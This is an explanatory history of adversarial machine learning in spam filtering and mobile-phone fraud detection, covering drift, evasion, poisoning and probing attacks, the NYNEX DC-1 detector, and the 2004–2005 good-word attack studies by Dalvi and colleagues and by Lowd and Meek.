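# Why companies fighting fraud and spam wanted machine learning that withstands attackers

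## Why spam and fraud detectors face opponents who adapt

Email providers, banks, advertising networks and antivirus companies all depend on classifiers to separate harmful items from harmless ones. A classifier is a program that assigns an item, such as an email or a payment, to a class, such as spam or legitimate. Engineers usually build one by collecting past items, attaching the correct class (the label) to each, and running a learning algorithm. The algorithm fits a weight to every feature, a measured property such as a word in the email, the IP address it came from or the payment amount. The classifier then applies those weights to new items.

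Adversarial machine learning is the study of machine learning systems that somebody is trying to defeat. Many people know it from doctored photographs that fool image recognition software, but companies that filter spam and block fraud were already losing money to attackers in the 1990s and early 2000s.

A spammer makes money only from messages that arrive, and a thief with a stolen card number only from payments that clear. Both gain when the classifier fails, so both have a reason to change what they send once it starts to work. Ordinary prediction has no such opponent. A retailer's forecast of umbrella sales, for example, has no effect on the rain. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) starts from the observation that in fields like spam and fraud detection, putting a detector into use changes the data until the detector stops working. Early spam filters did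 well until spammers learned to insert innocent words and to break up suspicious ones with stray punctuation. Once filters could detect those tricks, spammers found others.

### Change that depends on the detector

Machine learning already had a term, concept drift, for change over time in the data a classifier sees, whether or not anyone intends it. Spam drifts a lot, and some of that drift would occur even if nobody filtered spam. Fawcett's 2003 paper from Hewlett-Packard's laboratories, *"In vivo" spam filtering*, tracked weekly word counts in an archive of spam from 2002. "Christmas" surged late in the year. Words from the "Nigerian money" scam, in which the sender asks for help moving a fortune out of a Nigerian bank, surged together in a single week. In April 2003 sellers used spam to advertise playing cards showing "Iraq's Most Wanted", and within months few of the words peculiar to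 that campaign still helped identify spam.

The usual remedy for drift is to retrain the classifier on newer labelled data. Dalvi and colleagues objected that methods built for drift allow the data to change over time but do not allow the change to be "a function of the classifier itself". Ordinary drift isn't directed at the classifier, so only some of it does harm. Spammers who adapt change their messages to exploit whatever the current filter misses, and they would make different changes against a different filter. A company therefore can't fully judge a new filter by testing it on last month's mail, because spammers wrote that mail to get past the old filter.

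Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) point out in *The security of machine learning* that many learning methods assume training data and future data come from the same distribution. Under that assumption, a low error rate on the training data is a reason to expect a low error rate on future data. An attacker who controls even some of the data can deliberately break the assumption.

In 2003, about 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail, Microsoft's webmail service, hid words by writing letters as numeric codes, which the recipient's screen turned back into text. Microsoft and others began to detect the codes, and by 2004 the share had fallen to zero. Over the same period, a related trick that was harder to detect, splitting words with invisible tags, rose from 7% to 15% of spam. Spammers were probably adapting to the filters, since a change in what they were selling would be unlikely to produce this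 shift.

Dalvi and colleagues also ran a small test comparing ordinary drift with deliberate evasion. As a stand-in for drift, they trained a filter on one collection of email and applied it to another. It did only marginally worse than a filter trained on the second collection. Then they simulated a spammer who edited messages to get past the filter. The filter had missed between a fifth and a third of the spam in the first collection, depending on how cautiously they set it, but it missed more than four-fifths of the edited spam. The gap between the effects of drift and evasion was probably smaller in a real company's mail, because two collections of a few thousand messages at most are a weak stand-in for drift, and the simulated spammer knew everything about the filter.

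Some defences make sense only when the data change in response to the detector. Fawcett suggested that companies might conceal the techniques they deploy or build deception into them, but neither would help with changes that happen regardless of the detector, such as those at Christmas. Microsoft seems to have agreed about concealment. When Microsoft researcher Joshua Goodman spoke about the company's filters at a conference at MIT in January 2003, he declined to name the algorithms, according to Devers (2003) in *2003 MIT Spam Conference*.

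### Evasion, poisoning and probing

Evasion means changing a malicious item so that a trained classifier lets it through, without changing the classifier itself. For example, a spammer might write "v.ia.g.ra" instead of "Viagra", or a fraudster might split one large payment into several small ones.

Poisoning is corrupting the data or labels from which a classifier learns. Barreno and colleagues described a hypothetical spammer who plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends a harmless message, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two contain the same words, so a filter that ignores word order cannot tell them apart. If the company retrains the filter on the harmless message before the real campaign begins, the filter will learn to pass both. An attacker can also send spam stuffed with everyday words, so that the retrained filter treats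 those words as suspicious and blocks legitimate mail. Practitioners worried about poisoning early on. At the MIT conference, Paul Judge of CipherTrust, an email security company, argued for shared public databases of spam and legitimate mail, and Devers recorded the accompanying warning that spammers could fill them with false data.

Attackers can probe a classifier by sending it test items to learn what it blocks. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, by Lowd and Meek, distinguishes passive attacks, in which the spammer must guess what the filter favours, from active ones, in which the spammer sends test messages and sees which arrive. An active attack requires a user's access to the filter, which a spammer can get from a free webmail service by opening an account.

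### Two kinds of error, and the rarity of fraud

A false positive is a legitimate item that the classifier flags as malicious, and a false negative is a malicious item that it passes as legitimate. Most classifiers give each item a score and compare it with a threshold. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so a stricter spam filter stops more spam but also blocks more legitimate mail.

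Class imbalance, the rarity of malicious items among legitimate ones, worsens the trade-off between catching fraud and raising false alarms. Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. If its classifier catches 90% of the frauds and has a false positive rate of 1%, it raises 900 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are real. This problem is hard to see from overall accuracy, because the classifier is right on 98.99% of payments, while a program that approved everything would be right on 99.9%. For half its alarms to be real while still catching 90% of the frauds, the bank would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.09%.

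Now suppose that the fraudsters adapt and the share of fraud that the classifier catches drops from 90% to 50%. The bank can catch some of the missed fraud by lowering the threshold, but if that raises the false positive rate from 1% to 2%, it adds 9,990 false alarms to catch at most a few hundred more frauds. Successful evasion therefore means that the bank loses more money to fraud and, if it lowers the threshold, blocks more honest customers' cards.

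Spam is different because it isn't rare. Fawcett cited research collections in which it made up anything from 16.6% to 88.2% of messages. False positives matter in spam filtering because each one can do serious harm. An unwanted advertisement wastes a moment of the reader's time, but missing a job offer may be much worse. Fawcett also reported an argument from Ken Schneider of Brightmail, a filtering company, that if a filter removes even a little legitimate mail, users have to start checking the spam folder, which leaves little point in filtering. Microsoft put a spam filter into a 1999 release of its Outlook Express mail program, and the greeting card company Blue Mountain sued because the filter was classifying its cards as spam. According to Devers, Goodman said that this had made Microsoft very reluctant to release new filters.

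### How a naive Bayes filter scores a message

The standard spam filter of the period used naive Bayes, a method that treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. It is "naive" because it assumes that, within spam and within legitimate mail, the appearance of one word has no bearing on the appearance of another. That is false (think of "credit" and "card"), but it keeps the arithmetic simple. From the training mail the filter counts how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate messages. Lowd and Meek wrote the result as a sum:

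score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + the sum, over the words, of log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

The first term reflects the share of all mail that is spam. Each later term is a word's weight, or log-odds, which is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. Our example is the message "cheap pills delivered tomorrow", with invented frequencies and natural logarithms. For simplicity, we count only the words that are present.

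| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of legitimate mail containing it | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cheap | 6% | 0.8% | +2.01 |
| pills | 4% | 0.2% | +3.00 |
| delivered | 5% | 3% | +0.51 |
| tomorrow | 3% | 5% | −0.51 |

If half of all mail is spam, the first term is zero and the score is 5.01, which corresponds to odds of 150 to 1 that the message is spam. Whether the filter should block it depends on how harmful each kind of error is. In their experiments, Dalvi and colleagues assigned a value of 1 to each correct decision, −1 to a missed spam message, and −10, −100 or −1,000 to a blocked legitimate message. Blocking is worthwhile when its expected value exceeds that of letting the message through. With a penalty of 100, this happens when the odds exceed 50.5 to 1, a score of 3.92, so the filter blocks the message. With a penalty of 1,000, the threshold rises to 500.5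 to 1, a score of 6.22, and the filter lets the message through.

With the threshold still at 3.92, a spammer could get the message through by adding one word, "meeting", which appears in 1% of spam and 4% of legitimate mail. Its weight of −1.39 lowers the score to 3.62. Misspelling "pills" in a way the filter has no record of would also work, because it would take 3.00 off the score. Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, observed that the only ways past such a filter are to use more good words or fewer bad ones.

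Other spammers will copy what works. Once "meeting" turns up in 4% of spam as well, retraining brings its weight to zero and the trick stops working. The word became common in spam because the filter had given it a negative weight, which is the dependence Dalvi and colleagues had in mind. Honest senders also lose, because the word no longer helps a message about a real meeting get past the filter.

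In August 2003 Graham, a programmer whose essay the year before had made these filters popular, did not think spammers were making progress. His own filter still caught over 99.7% of spam, but it handled only one person's mail. At the MIT conference, Matt Sergeant of MessageLabs, which filtered mail for businesses, said that methods with a 99% success rate for a single user fell to between 80% and 95% across many users, because people disagree about what spam is. A shared filter is probably also easier to attack, since words that get a message past it for one recipient work for every recipient.

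### Where companies met researchers

Companies were involved from early on. In July 1997 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a workshop on fraud detection and risk management in Providence, Rhode Island. Two of its four organisers worked at the telephone company Bell Atlantic and a third at General Electric. More than fifty people came, about half from universities and half from companies. They discussed, among other difficulties, that fraud is rare, that some errors cost more than others, and that criminals invent new methods as detection improves.

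Meetings that covered spam became frequent after 2002. The MIT conference of January 2003 had speakers from Microsoft, Brightmail, MessageLabs and CipherTrust. That August, a workshop on text classification in working systems met alongside KDD, the main data mining conference. People from Accenture, Thomson and LexisNexis helped to organise it, and David Lewis's call for talks (2003) listed spam filtering among the topics. Microsoft co-sponsored the first Conference on Email and Anti-Spam in 2004 and the second in 2005, where one of the two invited speakers was a vice president of AOL. Microsoft authors wrote 7 of the 26 papers accepted for 2005, according to Knies's *Keeping E-Mail Safe*, an article from Microsoft itself. Going by Knies's summaries, only one of the seven, Lowd and Meek's, was about defeating a learned spam filter. Others dealt with sorting an inbox or tracing spammers for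 lawsuits. The count is therefore good evidence that Microsoft cared about email, but weaker evidence that it wanted a theory of learning under attack.

Lowd and Meek's paper is better evidence because Christopher Meek worked at Microsoft Research and the data came from Hotmail, where volunteers labelled some of the messages they received. The paper used 500,000 of these messages for training and another 10,000 for testing. The same year, Lowd and Meek also wrote *Adversarial Learning*, on how an attacker could learn enough about a classifier to beat it. Two years later, in 2007, Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen of Google presented *The War Against Spam* at a NIPS workshop on machine learning in adversarial environments. It described how the company used machine learning against email abuse.

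Researchers had less public data on fraud than on spam. In 2003, Fawcett knew of no public collection of real fraudulent transactions, and even partner companies usually required a non-disclosure agreement before sharing any. Outsiders could collect spam by opening an email account, which helps explain why so much of the early research is about spam. Much of that research came from universities. *Adversarial Classification*, for example, came from five researchers at the University of Washington.

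In 2014 Szegedy and colleagues drew wide attention by showing that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misidentify a picture. Most researchers came to use "adversarial robustness" to mean resistance to such changes. In *Wild Patterns* (2017), Biggio and Roli complained that many papers dated the whole field from that discovery, although work on spam filters had begun it ten years earlier. Spammers also have more freedom than an attacker whose changes to a picture must go unnoticed, because they can change a message visibly as long as it still makes its sales pitch.

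## Cloned mobile phones at NYNEX in the 1990s

In the mid-1990s, before he worked on spam, Tom Fawcett researched telephone fraud with Foster Provost at NYNEX, the telephone company for New York and New England. They built a system called DC-1, which learned to recognise when a thief was making calls on a customer's mobile phone account. Thieves gained access to these accounts by cloning phones, copying the numbers that identify one phone into another.

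At the time, a mobile phone identified itself by broadcasting two numbers, one for the handset and one for the account. It sent them unencrypted, so anyone nearby with a suitable scanner could record them. Programming the stolen numbers into a second phone took 10 to 15 minutes, according to *Cellular Telephone Cloning* (Biderman, Blanchard and colleagues, 2000), a report for the US Sentencing Commission. The network could not tell the two phones apart and billed calls from both to the victim.

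A stolen pair sold on the street for $5 to $50, according to an industry figure that Fawcett and Provost (1996) quoted in *Combining Data Mining and Machine Learning for Effective User Profiling*. The trade paper RCR Wireless reported in *Both Bandits and Crimefighters Are Sophisticated in Fraud Fight* that the price of a ready-made cloned phone had fallen from $1,500 to $500 or less, and that some phones held up to 100 stolen pairs. If a carrier shut off one of those pairs, the thief could still have up to 99 others. Cloned phones also appealed to criminals because nobody could trace the calls to them.

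Carriers refunded customers for the fraudulent calls and absorbed the loss. *Is Wireless Fraud on the Decline?* (Gregson, 1999) reports that the industry association put the loss at more than $800 million at the end of 1996, or 4% of revenue. Such totals are rough. Bolton and Hand pointed out in a 2002 review of fraud detection that some of the value of stolen calls is a loss only if the thief would otherwise have paid for them, and that operators who want tougher laws may give high estimates. But carriers certainly lost some cash. Most of the calls went to landlines, which cost the carrier money, and when a thief used a clone outside the carrier's territory, the carrier owed another company retail rates for the calls.

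### Why fixed checks and hand tuning were not enough

The lasting solution was authentication, in which the phone uses a secret key to prove its identity to the network. But Fawcett and Provost (1997) noted in *Adaptive Fraud Detection* that about thirty million phones in the United States could not do this. Some carriers made customers enter a PIN before each call, but the phones also broadcast the PIN unencrypted. In the meantime, carriers had to look for fraud in their call records.

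Two checks for cloned phones were standard. A collision check looks for calls on one account that overlap in time. A velocity check looks for calls too far apart for one person to have made both, such as one from New York and another from Los Angeles 20 minutes later. Both checks work only if the real customer uses the phone at about the same time as the thief, so they almost never detect cloning when the customer keeps the phone for emergencies.

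Carriers could also buy software that compared each customer's calls with that customer's usual behaviour. Analysts had to guess which patterns mattered, enter them and adjust the thresholds by trial and error. In *Automatic design of fraud detection systems*, the patent that came out of the NYNEX work, Fawcett and Provost estimated that this took "several staff-months". They added that fraud differed by region and was changing more and more often, so a carrier might need a replacement detector within a day or so.

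AT&T had similar trouble. Becker, Volinsky and Wilks recalled in *Fraud Detection in Telecommunications* (2009) that an early system there had about 30,000 thresholds, which were hard to manage and still did not treat customers individually. Fraudsters might also probe the system, working out a threshold by noticing when the company cut them off.

### How DC-1 built a detector

Fawcett and Provost first tried to classify calls individually, without success. Honest customers sometimes make odd calls, and a call that is odd for one customer is routine for another. Suppose half the customers live in New York and half in Los Angeles, and thieves use the New York accounts in Los Angeles and the Los Angeles accounts in New York. A call's origin doesn't help detect fraud when all the records are pooled, although a call from Los Angeles on a New York account is very suspicious. DC-1 therefore compared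 a whole day of calls on one account, which Fawcett and Provost called an account-day, with that account's past calls. It built its detector in three steps.

**Learning the rules.** A program went through accounts that thieves had cloned and, within each one, looked for conditions that separated the thief's calls from the customer's. In one account, for example, a call made from the Bronx at night had an 89% probability of being fraudulent. Many rules fitted only one account, so the program favoured those it had found in many accounts, and stopped adding rules for an account once that account had enough. From 3,630 rules that each applied to at least two accounts, it kept 99.

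**Turning rules into monitors.** The Bronx rule would raise constant false alarms about somebody who lives in the Bronx. DC-1 therefore used each rule to build monitors, small programs that first measured what was normal for a customer over 30 days without fraud. One kind recorded the highest number of matching calls in a day, and afterwards gave a 1 on any day that exceeded it and a 0 otherwise. The other kind recorded the mean and standard deviation of the minutes spent on matching calls each day:

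output = (today's minutes − mean) / standard deviation, or 0 if today's minutes are not above the mean

If a customer averaged five minutes of calls a night from the Bronx, with a standard deviation of two, a night with 15 minutes would give (15 − 5) / 2 = 5, and a night with three minutes would give 0. If the customer's habits were more erratic, with a standard deviation of five, 15 minutes would give only 2. For a customer with no variation, such as one who had never called from the Bronx at night, the monitor gave the number of minutes itself.

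Each of the 99 rules had two monitors, and a selection step cut these 198 monitors to eleven. A learning algorithm then used account-days labelled as fraudulent or legitimate to set a weight for each monitor. The detector raised an alarm when the weighted sum of the monitors' outputs passed a threshold. Fawcett and Provost also tried neural networks with an extra layer, which did better on the training data but worse on the test data.

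### What the experiment found

The data covered four months of calls in the New York City area. DC-1 learned its rules from 879 accounts with over 500,000 calls. About 3,600 other accounts supplied the account-days. Each run used 10,000 account-days for training and 5,000 from different accounts for testing. One in five account-days in each set was fraudulent.

The labels came from refunds, which made them messy. A customer and a company representative would agree on the dates of the fraud, and the company would refund most of the calls between those dates, including some that the customer had probably made. At one point the program found that a cell site number of 0 was an excellent sign of fraud. The refund process sometimes erased or replaced that field, so the program had learned to detect refunds. Fawcett and Provost removed the records with such values.

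They priced a false alarm at $5, for an analyst's time, and a missed day of fraud at 40 cents per minute of the thief's calls. They set each detector's threshold to minimise total cost on the training data. The table gives average results over ten runs, with costs for 5,000 account-days.

| Detector | Accuracy | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm on every account-day | 20% | $20,000 |
| No alarms | 80% | $18,111 |
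| Collision and velocity checks | 82% | $17,578 |
| Better of two classifiers of single calls, with a monitor added | 88% | $8,611 |
| Best single DC-1 monitor (evening calls) | 85% | $7,940 |
| Unusually high usage | 85% | $6,938 |
| Thirteen hand-built methods combined | 88% | $6,557 |
| DC-1 | 91% | $5,403 |
| DC-1 and the hand-built methods together | 91% | $5,078 |

The collision and velocity checks saved only 3% of the cost of doing nothing. Their alarms were nearly always right, but on many days of fraud there was no collision or impossible journey to find. DC-1 saved 70%, and a much simpler alarm for unusually high usage achieved 88% of DC-1's saving. Fawcett and Provost thought this figure overstated the simple alarm's value, because its mistakes would annoy the company's best customers and the $5 assumed for each false alarm was probably too low to reflect that.

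DC-1's lead over the hand-built methods is less certain than it appears from the table. The gap of $1,154 is a little over twice the standard deviation of either figure across the ten runs. A year earlier, Fawcett and Provost had reported the opposite result, with a hand-built detector costing $3,303 against $5,442 for DC-1. They later found that they had developed some of the hand-built methods on accounts that were also in the test data. Once they separated the two, the hand-built detector's cost roughly doubled, even though by then it combined thirteen methods instead of seven. The correction was clearly right, but they were still comparing DC-1 with a detector they had assembled themselves, because carriers and software vendors kept the performance of their real systems secret.

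The test of adaptation was narrower than the paper's title implies. Fawcett and Provost trained one detector on data with 20% fraud and kept it fixed while they varied the share of fraud from 25% down to 1%. They let a second detector reset its alarm threshold for each new share. The second consistently cost less, and its advantage grew as the share moved further from 20%. However, this test changed only the amount of fraud, not the thieves' behaviour. The main experiment did not cover new behaviour either, because the training and test accounts were randomly selected from the same four months. Nobody measured how quickly a detector's performance declined over time, or how much of it rebuilding the detector would restore.

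Fraud was also far more common in the main experiment than it would be for a carrier, so false alarms would be a bigger problem in practice than they appear in the table.

### Fast rebuilding, and what the thieves did next

NYNEX filed for the patent in August 1996 and received it two years later. DC-1's selling point was speed. It needed several hours of computer time, whereas the hand-built detector had taken several person-months, so a carrier could generate a new detector overnight from recent calls. Fawcett and Provost also expected this to deter thieves, who would avoid a carrier that adapted quickly "in favor of easier prey". Becker and colleagues described the same effect from AT&T's perspective, writing that fraud tends to move to a company's competitors when that company gets better at stopping it.

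DC-1 did not anticipate the thieves' response. It learned from fraud that customers had already reported, so a new trick had to work for a while before the system could learn it. In terms of a distinction that Dalvi and colleagues drew later, it treated fraud as fast drift. Provost described the problem in a 2002 comment on Bolton and Hand's review. Models of wireless fraud had learned the locations of "calling dens", places where people could buy calls on stolen accounts, and the criminals responded by running the dens from vans that drove around the city. Provost thought a system that could modify its own models during this arms race would be more satisfying, but was perhaps not yet practicable.

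Other telephone researchers worked to shorten the delay. In *Detecting Fraud in the Real World*, Cahill, Lambert and colleagues called DC-1's method an important advance but objected that it judged accounts only at the end of a fixed period and first needed 30 days without fraud. It therefore couldn't detect subscription fraud, in which someone opens an account with no intention of paying, because every call on such an account is fraudulent. They also warned that sophisticated fraudsters expect thresholds and keep their activity on any one account below them.

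Their own system, from Lucent's Bell Labs, scored every call as it happened. For each customer it kept a "signature", an estimate of how likely different kinds of call were on that account, and it compared this with a signature for fraud:

score = log [P(call | fraud) / P(call | this customer)]

If a kind of call makes up 20% of fraud but only 1% of a customer's calls, it scores log 20, or about 3.0. New customers started with a signature based on other people's accounts, chosen according to their first call or two. Each ordinary call then shifted the signature slightly, with a weight of perhaps 5%. Suspicious calls were left out so that a thief's calls would not gradually become part of the customer's signature. This was an early defence against something very like poisoning, although a patient thief whose calls scored low could presumably still shift the signature. Cahill and colleagues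 explained how to measure such a system's performance but gave no detection rates for their own, so we can't tell how much it improved on DC-1.

In the end, cloning was defeated mostly by authentication. Bell Atlantic NYNEX Mobile (1997), the carrier whose fraud department had advised Fawcett and Provost, announced that fraud had fallen by 70% since it introduced authentication in May 1996. It credited authentication and radio fingerprinting, which recognises a phone by the characteristics of its signal. Detection software was its second line of defence, and the company did not say whether any of it came from DC-1, which Fawcett and Provost had described in 1996 as "an initial prototype".

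Across the industry, reported fraud losses fell to around $150 million in 1998, about half of them from subscription fraud. Clarke, Kemper and Wyckoff (2001) concluded in *Controlling Cell Phone Fraud in the US* that technical measures had virtually eliminated cloning, and they saw little sign that the fraud had moved elsewhere. Michelle Wheeler of Lightbridge was more doubtful. She told Gregson that carriers could easily mistake subscription fraud for ordinary unpaid bills. Lightbridge sold fraud detection products, so she had a commercial reason to say this. But a manager at the carrier BellSouth had also heard that about a third of bad debt was really fraud, though she did not know whether the share was that high.

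## Added words against statistical spam filters, 2004–2005

By 2003 Tom Fawcett had moved to Hewlett-Packard's laboratories, where he argued that researchers were studying spam in too artificial a setting. Most of them treated it as static text classification. They took a fixed collection of labelled messages, trained a classifier on part of it and measured how well it sorted the rest. Fawcett wanted them to study spam "in vivo", on a real email account where new mail keeps arriving and the filter's mistakes affect the user.

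One of his reasons was that the proportion of spam varies a lot. In one person's mail, the daily share ranged from 32% to 90% over a month. The best choice of filter depends on this share and on how much each kind of error costs, and Fawcett used a measure that combines them:

(share of spam × cost of missing spam) / (share of spam × cost of missing spam + share of legitimate mail × cost of blocking it)

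If blocking a legitimate message is ten times as bad as missing a spam message, this measure ranged from 0.04 to 0.47 during the month, covering nearly half of the possible range from 0 to 1. The better of two filters at one point in that range may be the worse one at another, so someone who tests filters on a collection with a fixed share of spam can choose the wrong one.

Fawcett thought that spammers would find a way around every new filter, so filter designers would end up spending less time comparing learning algorithms and more time devising new features, such as one that treats stray punctuation inside a word as evidence of spam. His appeal for research on spam came from a company's laboratory, but it is weak evidence that companies wanted the research. He said he was recommending spam to benefit data mining, because the data were easy to get, and he was unsure whether spam filtering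 would benefit too.

### The spammer's cheapest disguise

A year later, Dalvi and colleagues described the contest between filter and spammer as a game. The company's decisions are scored as described earlier, and it loses the most when it blocks a legitimate message. The spammer gains 20 points for each spam message that gets through but loses points for every change to it, because changes can spoil the sales pitch. In two of the three versions they tested, the spammer lost 1 point for each word added or replaced, so it could make up to 20 such changes to a message without a net loss.

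Dalvi and colleagues had the players take turns. The filter starts as ordinary naive Bayes, trained on undisguised spam. The spammer, who knows all of its weights, works out the best disguise, and then the company adjusts the filter to that disguise. Game theorists usually look for an equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Dalvi and colleagues didn't, because finding one would generally take far too much computation and because real opponents don't play perfectly.

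To get a blocked message through, the spammer must lower its score to the threshold. Each change lowers the score by some amount and takes some effort, and the spammer wants the set of changes that lowers the score enough with the least effort. This closely resembles the knapsack problem, in which a traveller with a small bag wants to pack the most valuable set of items that will fit.

Take the message "cheap pills delivered tomorrow" from the earlier example, which scored 5.01. If the penalty for blocking a legitimate message is 10, the filter blocks anything with odds above 5.5 to 1, which is a score of 1.70. The spammer therefore has to take 3.31 off the score. Suppose that four changes are available, again with invented numbers:

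| Change | Fall in score | Cost to the spammer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replace "pills" with "tablets" | 2.50 | 4 |
| Replace "cheap" with "affordable" | 1.50 | 3 |
| Add "meeting" | 1.39 | 2 |
| Add "regards" | 0.90 | 1 |

Using "tablets" and "regards" is enough to get the message past the filter. Together they take 3.40 off the score at a cost of 5, and no combination with a lower cost works. The obvious method, starting with the changes that lower the score most for their cost, would lead the spammer to add "regards", then "meeting", and still need "tablets", for a total cost of 7. Since a delivered message is worth 20, the spammer gains by disguising it. If it were worth only 4, the spammer would leave the message unchanged.

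Anyone can check all 16 combinations of four changes by hand, but a filter with thousands of words has far too many, and no known method quickly solves every large problem of this kind. Dalvi and colleagues got round this by rounding the scores to whole units. Their program worked out how to lower the score by one unit, two units and so on with the least effort, using only the first word, then the first two words, and reusing its earlier answers. The problem is easy if the spammer can only add words and each takes the same effort, because the spammer can just add the words with the most negative weights until the message gets through.

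### The filter's best reply

The disguised message, "cheap tablets delivered tomorrow regards", scores 1.61, so ordinary naive Bayes passes it. The adjusted filter also counts the messages that a spammer would have turned into this one. For a received message x′, the formula is:

P(x′ | spam, after disguise) = the sum of P(x | spam) over every message x that the spammer would send as x′

Suppose naive Bayes estimates that, before any disguise, the received wording makes up 5 in every million spam messages and 1 in every million legitimate ones. The original wording, with "pills", makes up 60 in every million spam messages, and the spammer would disguise all of those as the received wording. The filter adds the 60 to the 5. If half of all mail is spam, the odds that the message is spam rise from 5:1 to 65:1, and the filter blocks it. Other original wordings lead to the same disguise, and counting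 them would raise the odds further.

A program can't list every original message the spammer might have started from, so Dalvi and colleagues proved that some could be ruled out. For example, a spammer would not make a change that the message didn't need to get past the filter. With these shortcuts, the filter needed less than 5 milliseconds per message.

The formula assumes that spammers play perfectly. A perfect spammer would never send "cheap pills delivered tomorrow" undisguised, because disguising it takes little effort and is worthwhile. The formula therefore gives the undisguised message a probability of zero among spam, and the filter lets it through. Dalvi and colleagues counted this as a benefit, because it rescued legitimate messages that the ordinary filter had blocked, but it would also let in spam that the sender hadn't bothered to disguise.

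They tested the filters on Ling-Spam, a public collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. With a penalty of 10, the results were:

| What the spammer could do | Spam missed by ordinary naive Bayes | Spam missed by the adjusted filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 94 | not reported |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
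| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Added words got every spam message past the ordinary filter. Adjusting the filter undid all of that damage and about three-quarters of the damage from synonyms. The ordinary filter also blocked two legitimate messages in every version, whereas the adjusted filter blocked one in the synonym version and none in the others.

These results are close to the best the adjusted filter could achieve, because it was built for exactly the spammer it faced, with the same costs and the same list of synonyms. Ling-Spam is also unusual because its legitimate mail is about linguistics, so a few specialist terms were probably very strong evidence that a message was legitimate. Fawcett also mentioned doubts about whether mailing lists resemble the email most people receive.

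Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds, with the spammer adding words and both sides learning from the previous round. The adjusted filter beat ordinary naive Bayes every time, but its performance kept alternating between two levels. Once retraining has made "meeting" useless to the spammer, as in the earlier example, the spammer switches to "agenda". The next batch of spam hardly contains "meeting", so retraining on that batch makes "meeting" a good word again, and the spammer goes back to it. Each retraining used only the latest batch, so keeping some older spam might have broken the cycle.

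### Finding good words without knowing the weights

Daniel Lowd, a graduate student at the University of Washington, did part of his work on spam with Christopher Meek while visiting Microsoft Research. Lowd and Meek thought that Dalvi and colleagues had assumed an unrealistic spammer, who knew the filter completely and attacked it in the best possible way but didn't know that the company would adjust it. Real spammers are in roughly the opposite position, since they can't see the filter's weights but can often tell when their messages stop arriving.

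So Lowd and Meek asked how well a spammer could do with little or no knowledge of the weights. They studied the good word attack, in which a spammer adds words typical of legitimate email to a spam message so that a filter passes it. They trained two filters on the 500,000 labelled Hotmail messages. One used naive Bayes, and the other used maximum entropy, also called logistic regression, which sets all the weights together to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. Both were shared filters, trained on many users' mail, and the test messages went to different users in the first week or so of May 2004.

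Both filters had a false positive rate of 10%, which no email provider could accept, though some of the apparent errors were messages that users had mislabelled. At that rate, maximum entropy missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek also briefly tried a 5% rate, and the attacks worked even better.

In a passive attack, where the spammer has to guess which words will help, adding random dictionary words made spam more likely to be blocked, probably because so much spam already contained them. Words common in ordinary English helped, but getting half of the blocked spam through would have taken 845 to 2,110 of them. The best passive method was to choose words common in ordinary English but rare in spam, which anyone could identify from public collections of text.

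For active attacks, Lowd and Meek used two almost identical test messages, one just above the threshold and one just below it, so that adding a single word could change the result and show whether the word was good or bad. A longer version of the search also compared the good words with each other to find the strongest. The table shows how many added words got half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in brackets.

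| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passive, best word list | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Active, first good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Active, strongest good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The passive figures slightly overstate the spammer's success, because each is the best result from four word lists, and a spammer with no feedback would not know which list to use. The list from 1987 Reuters news articles did best of the four against naive Bayes but worst against maximum entropy, at 735 words.

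Whether 60,000 test messages are too many depends on the target. Lowd and Meek thought that sending even 100,000 would be reasonable to get 10 million messages through, but that 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. A provider the size of Hotmail was therefore worth much more effort than a small company with its own filter.

### Why the more accurate filter was easier to fool

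Maximum entropy made fewer mistakes than naive Bayes on ordinary mail, yet nine well-chosen words could get spam past it. It gave most words less weight than naive Bayes did but gave a few words much more, and an active attack is a way to find those few. Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights so that the typical blocked message was exactly 1 above the threshold. On this scale, the best single word against naive Bayes had a weight of −0.13, so adding it moved a typical blocked message 13% of the way to the threshold. The best word against maximum entropy had a weight of −0.63.

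A company that compared the two filters only on past mail would have chosen maximum entropy, which was weaker against a determined spammer. Maximum entropy would have been the better choice against a spammer who could only guess, because it did better on past mail and was somewhat harder to beat with passive attacks.

Lowd and Meek tried to fix the problem by training the maximum entropy filter to discourage large weights. Attacks then needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes. Discouraging large weights more strongly might have helped further but caused more errors on ordinary mail.

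In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek also proved a result about active attacks on filters that add up weights for the words present, as both of these did. If a spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, the spammer can always find a disguise that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes. The number of test messages required grows only moderately as the number of words increases. Dalvi and colleagues' assumption that the spammer knows every weight is therefore less unrealistic than it sounds, provided that the spammer can send enough test messages.

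### Retraining, if the company is fast enough

Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. They pointed out that if a company tried to detect lists of unrelated words, spammers could hide the good words in plausible text taken from the internet or written by a language model. Making the filter give inconsistent answers could confuse anyone testing it, but spammers could repeat each test and average the results, and the filter would be making deliberate mistakes on everybody's mail.

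To test retraining, they split 10,000 test messages into two halves. In one half, they disguised each spam message by adding random words, one at a time, from a list of 1,000 that an active attack had found. They stopped when the message got through or they had added 100 words. Then they retrained the filters on the original 500,000 messages plus this half, giving the new messages extra weight, and tested them on the other half.

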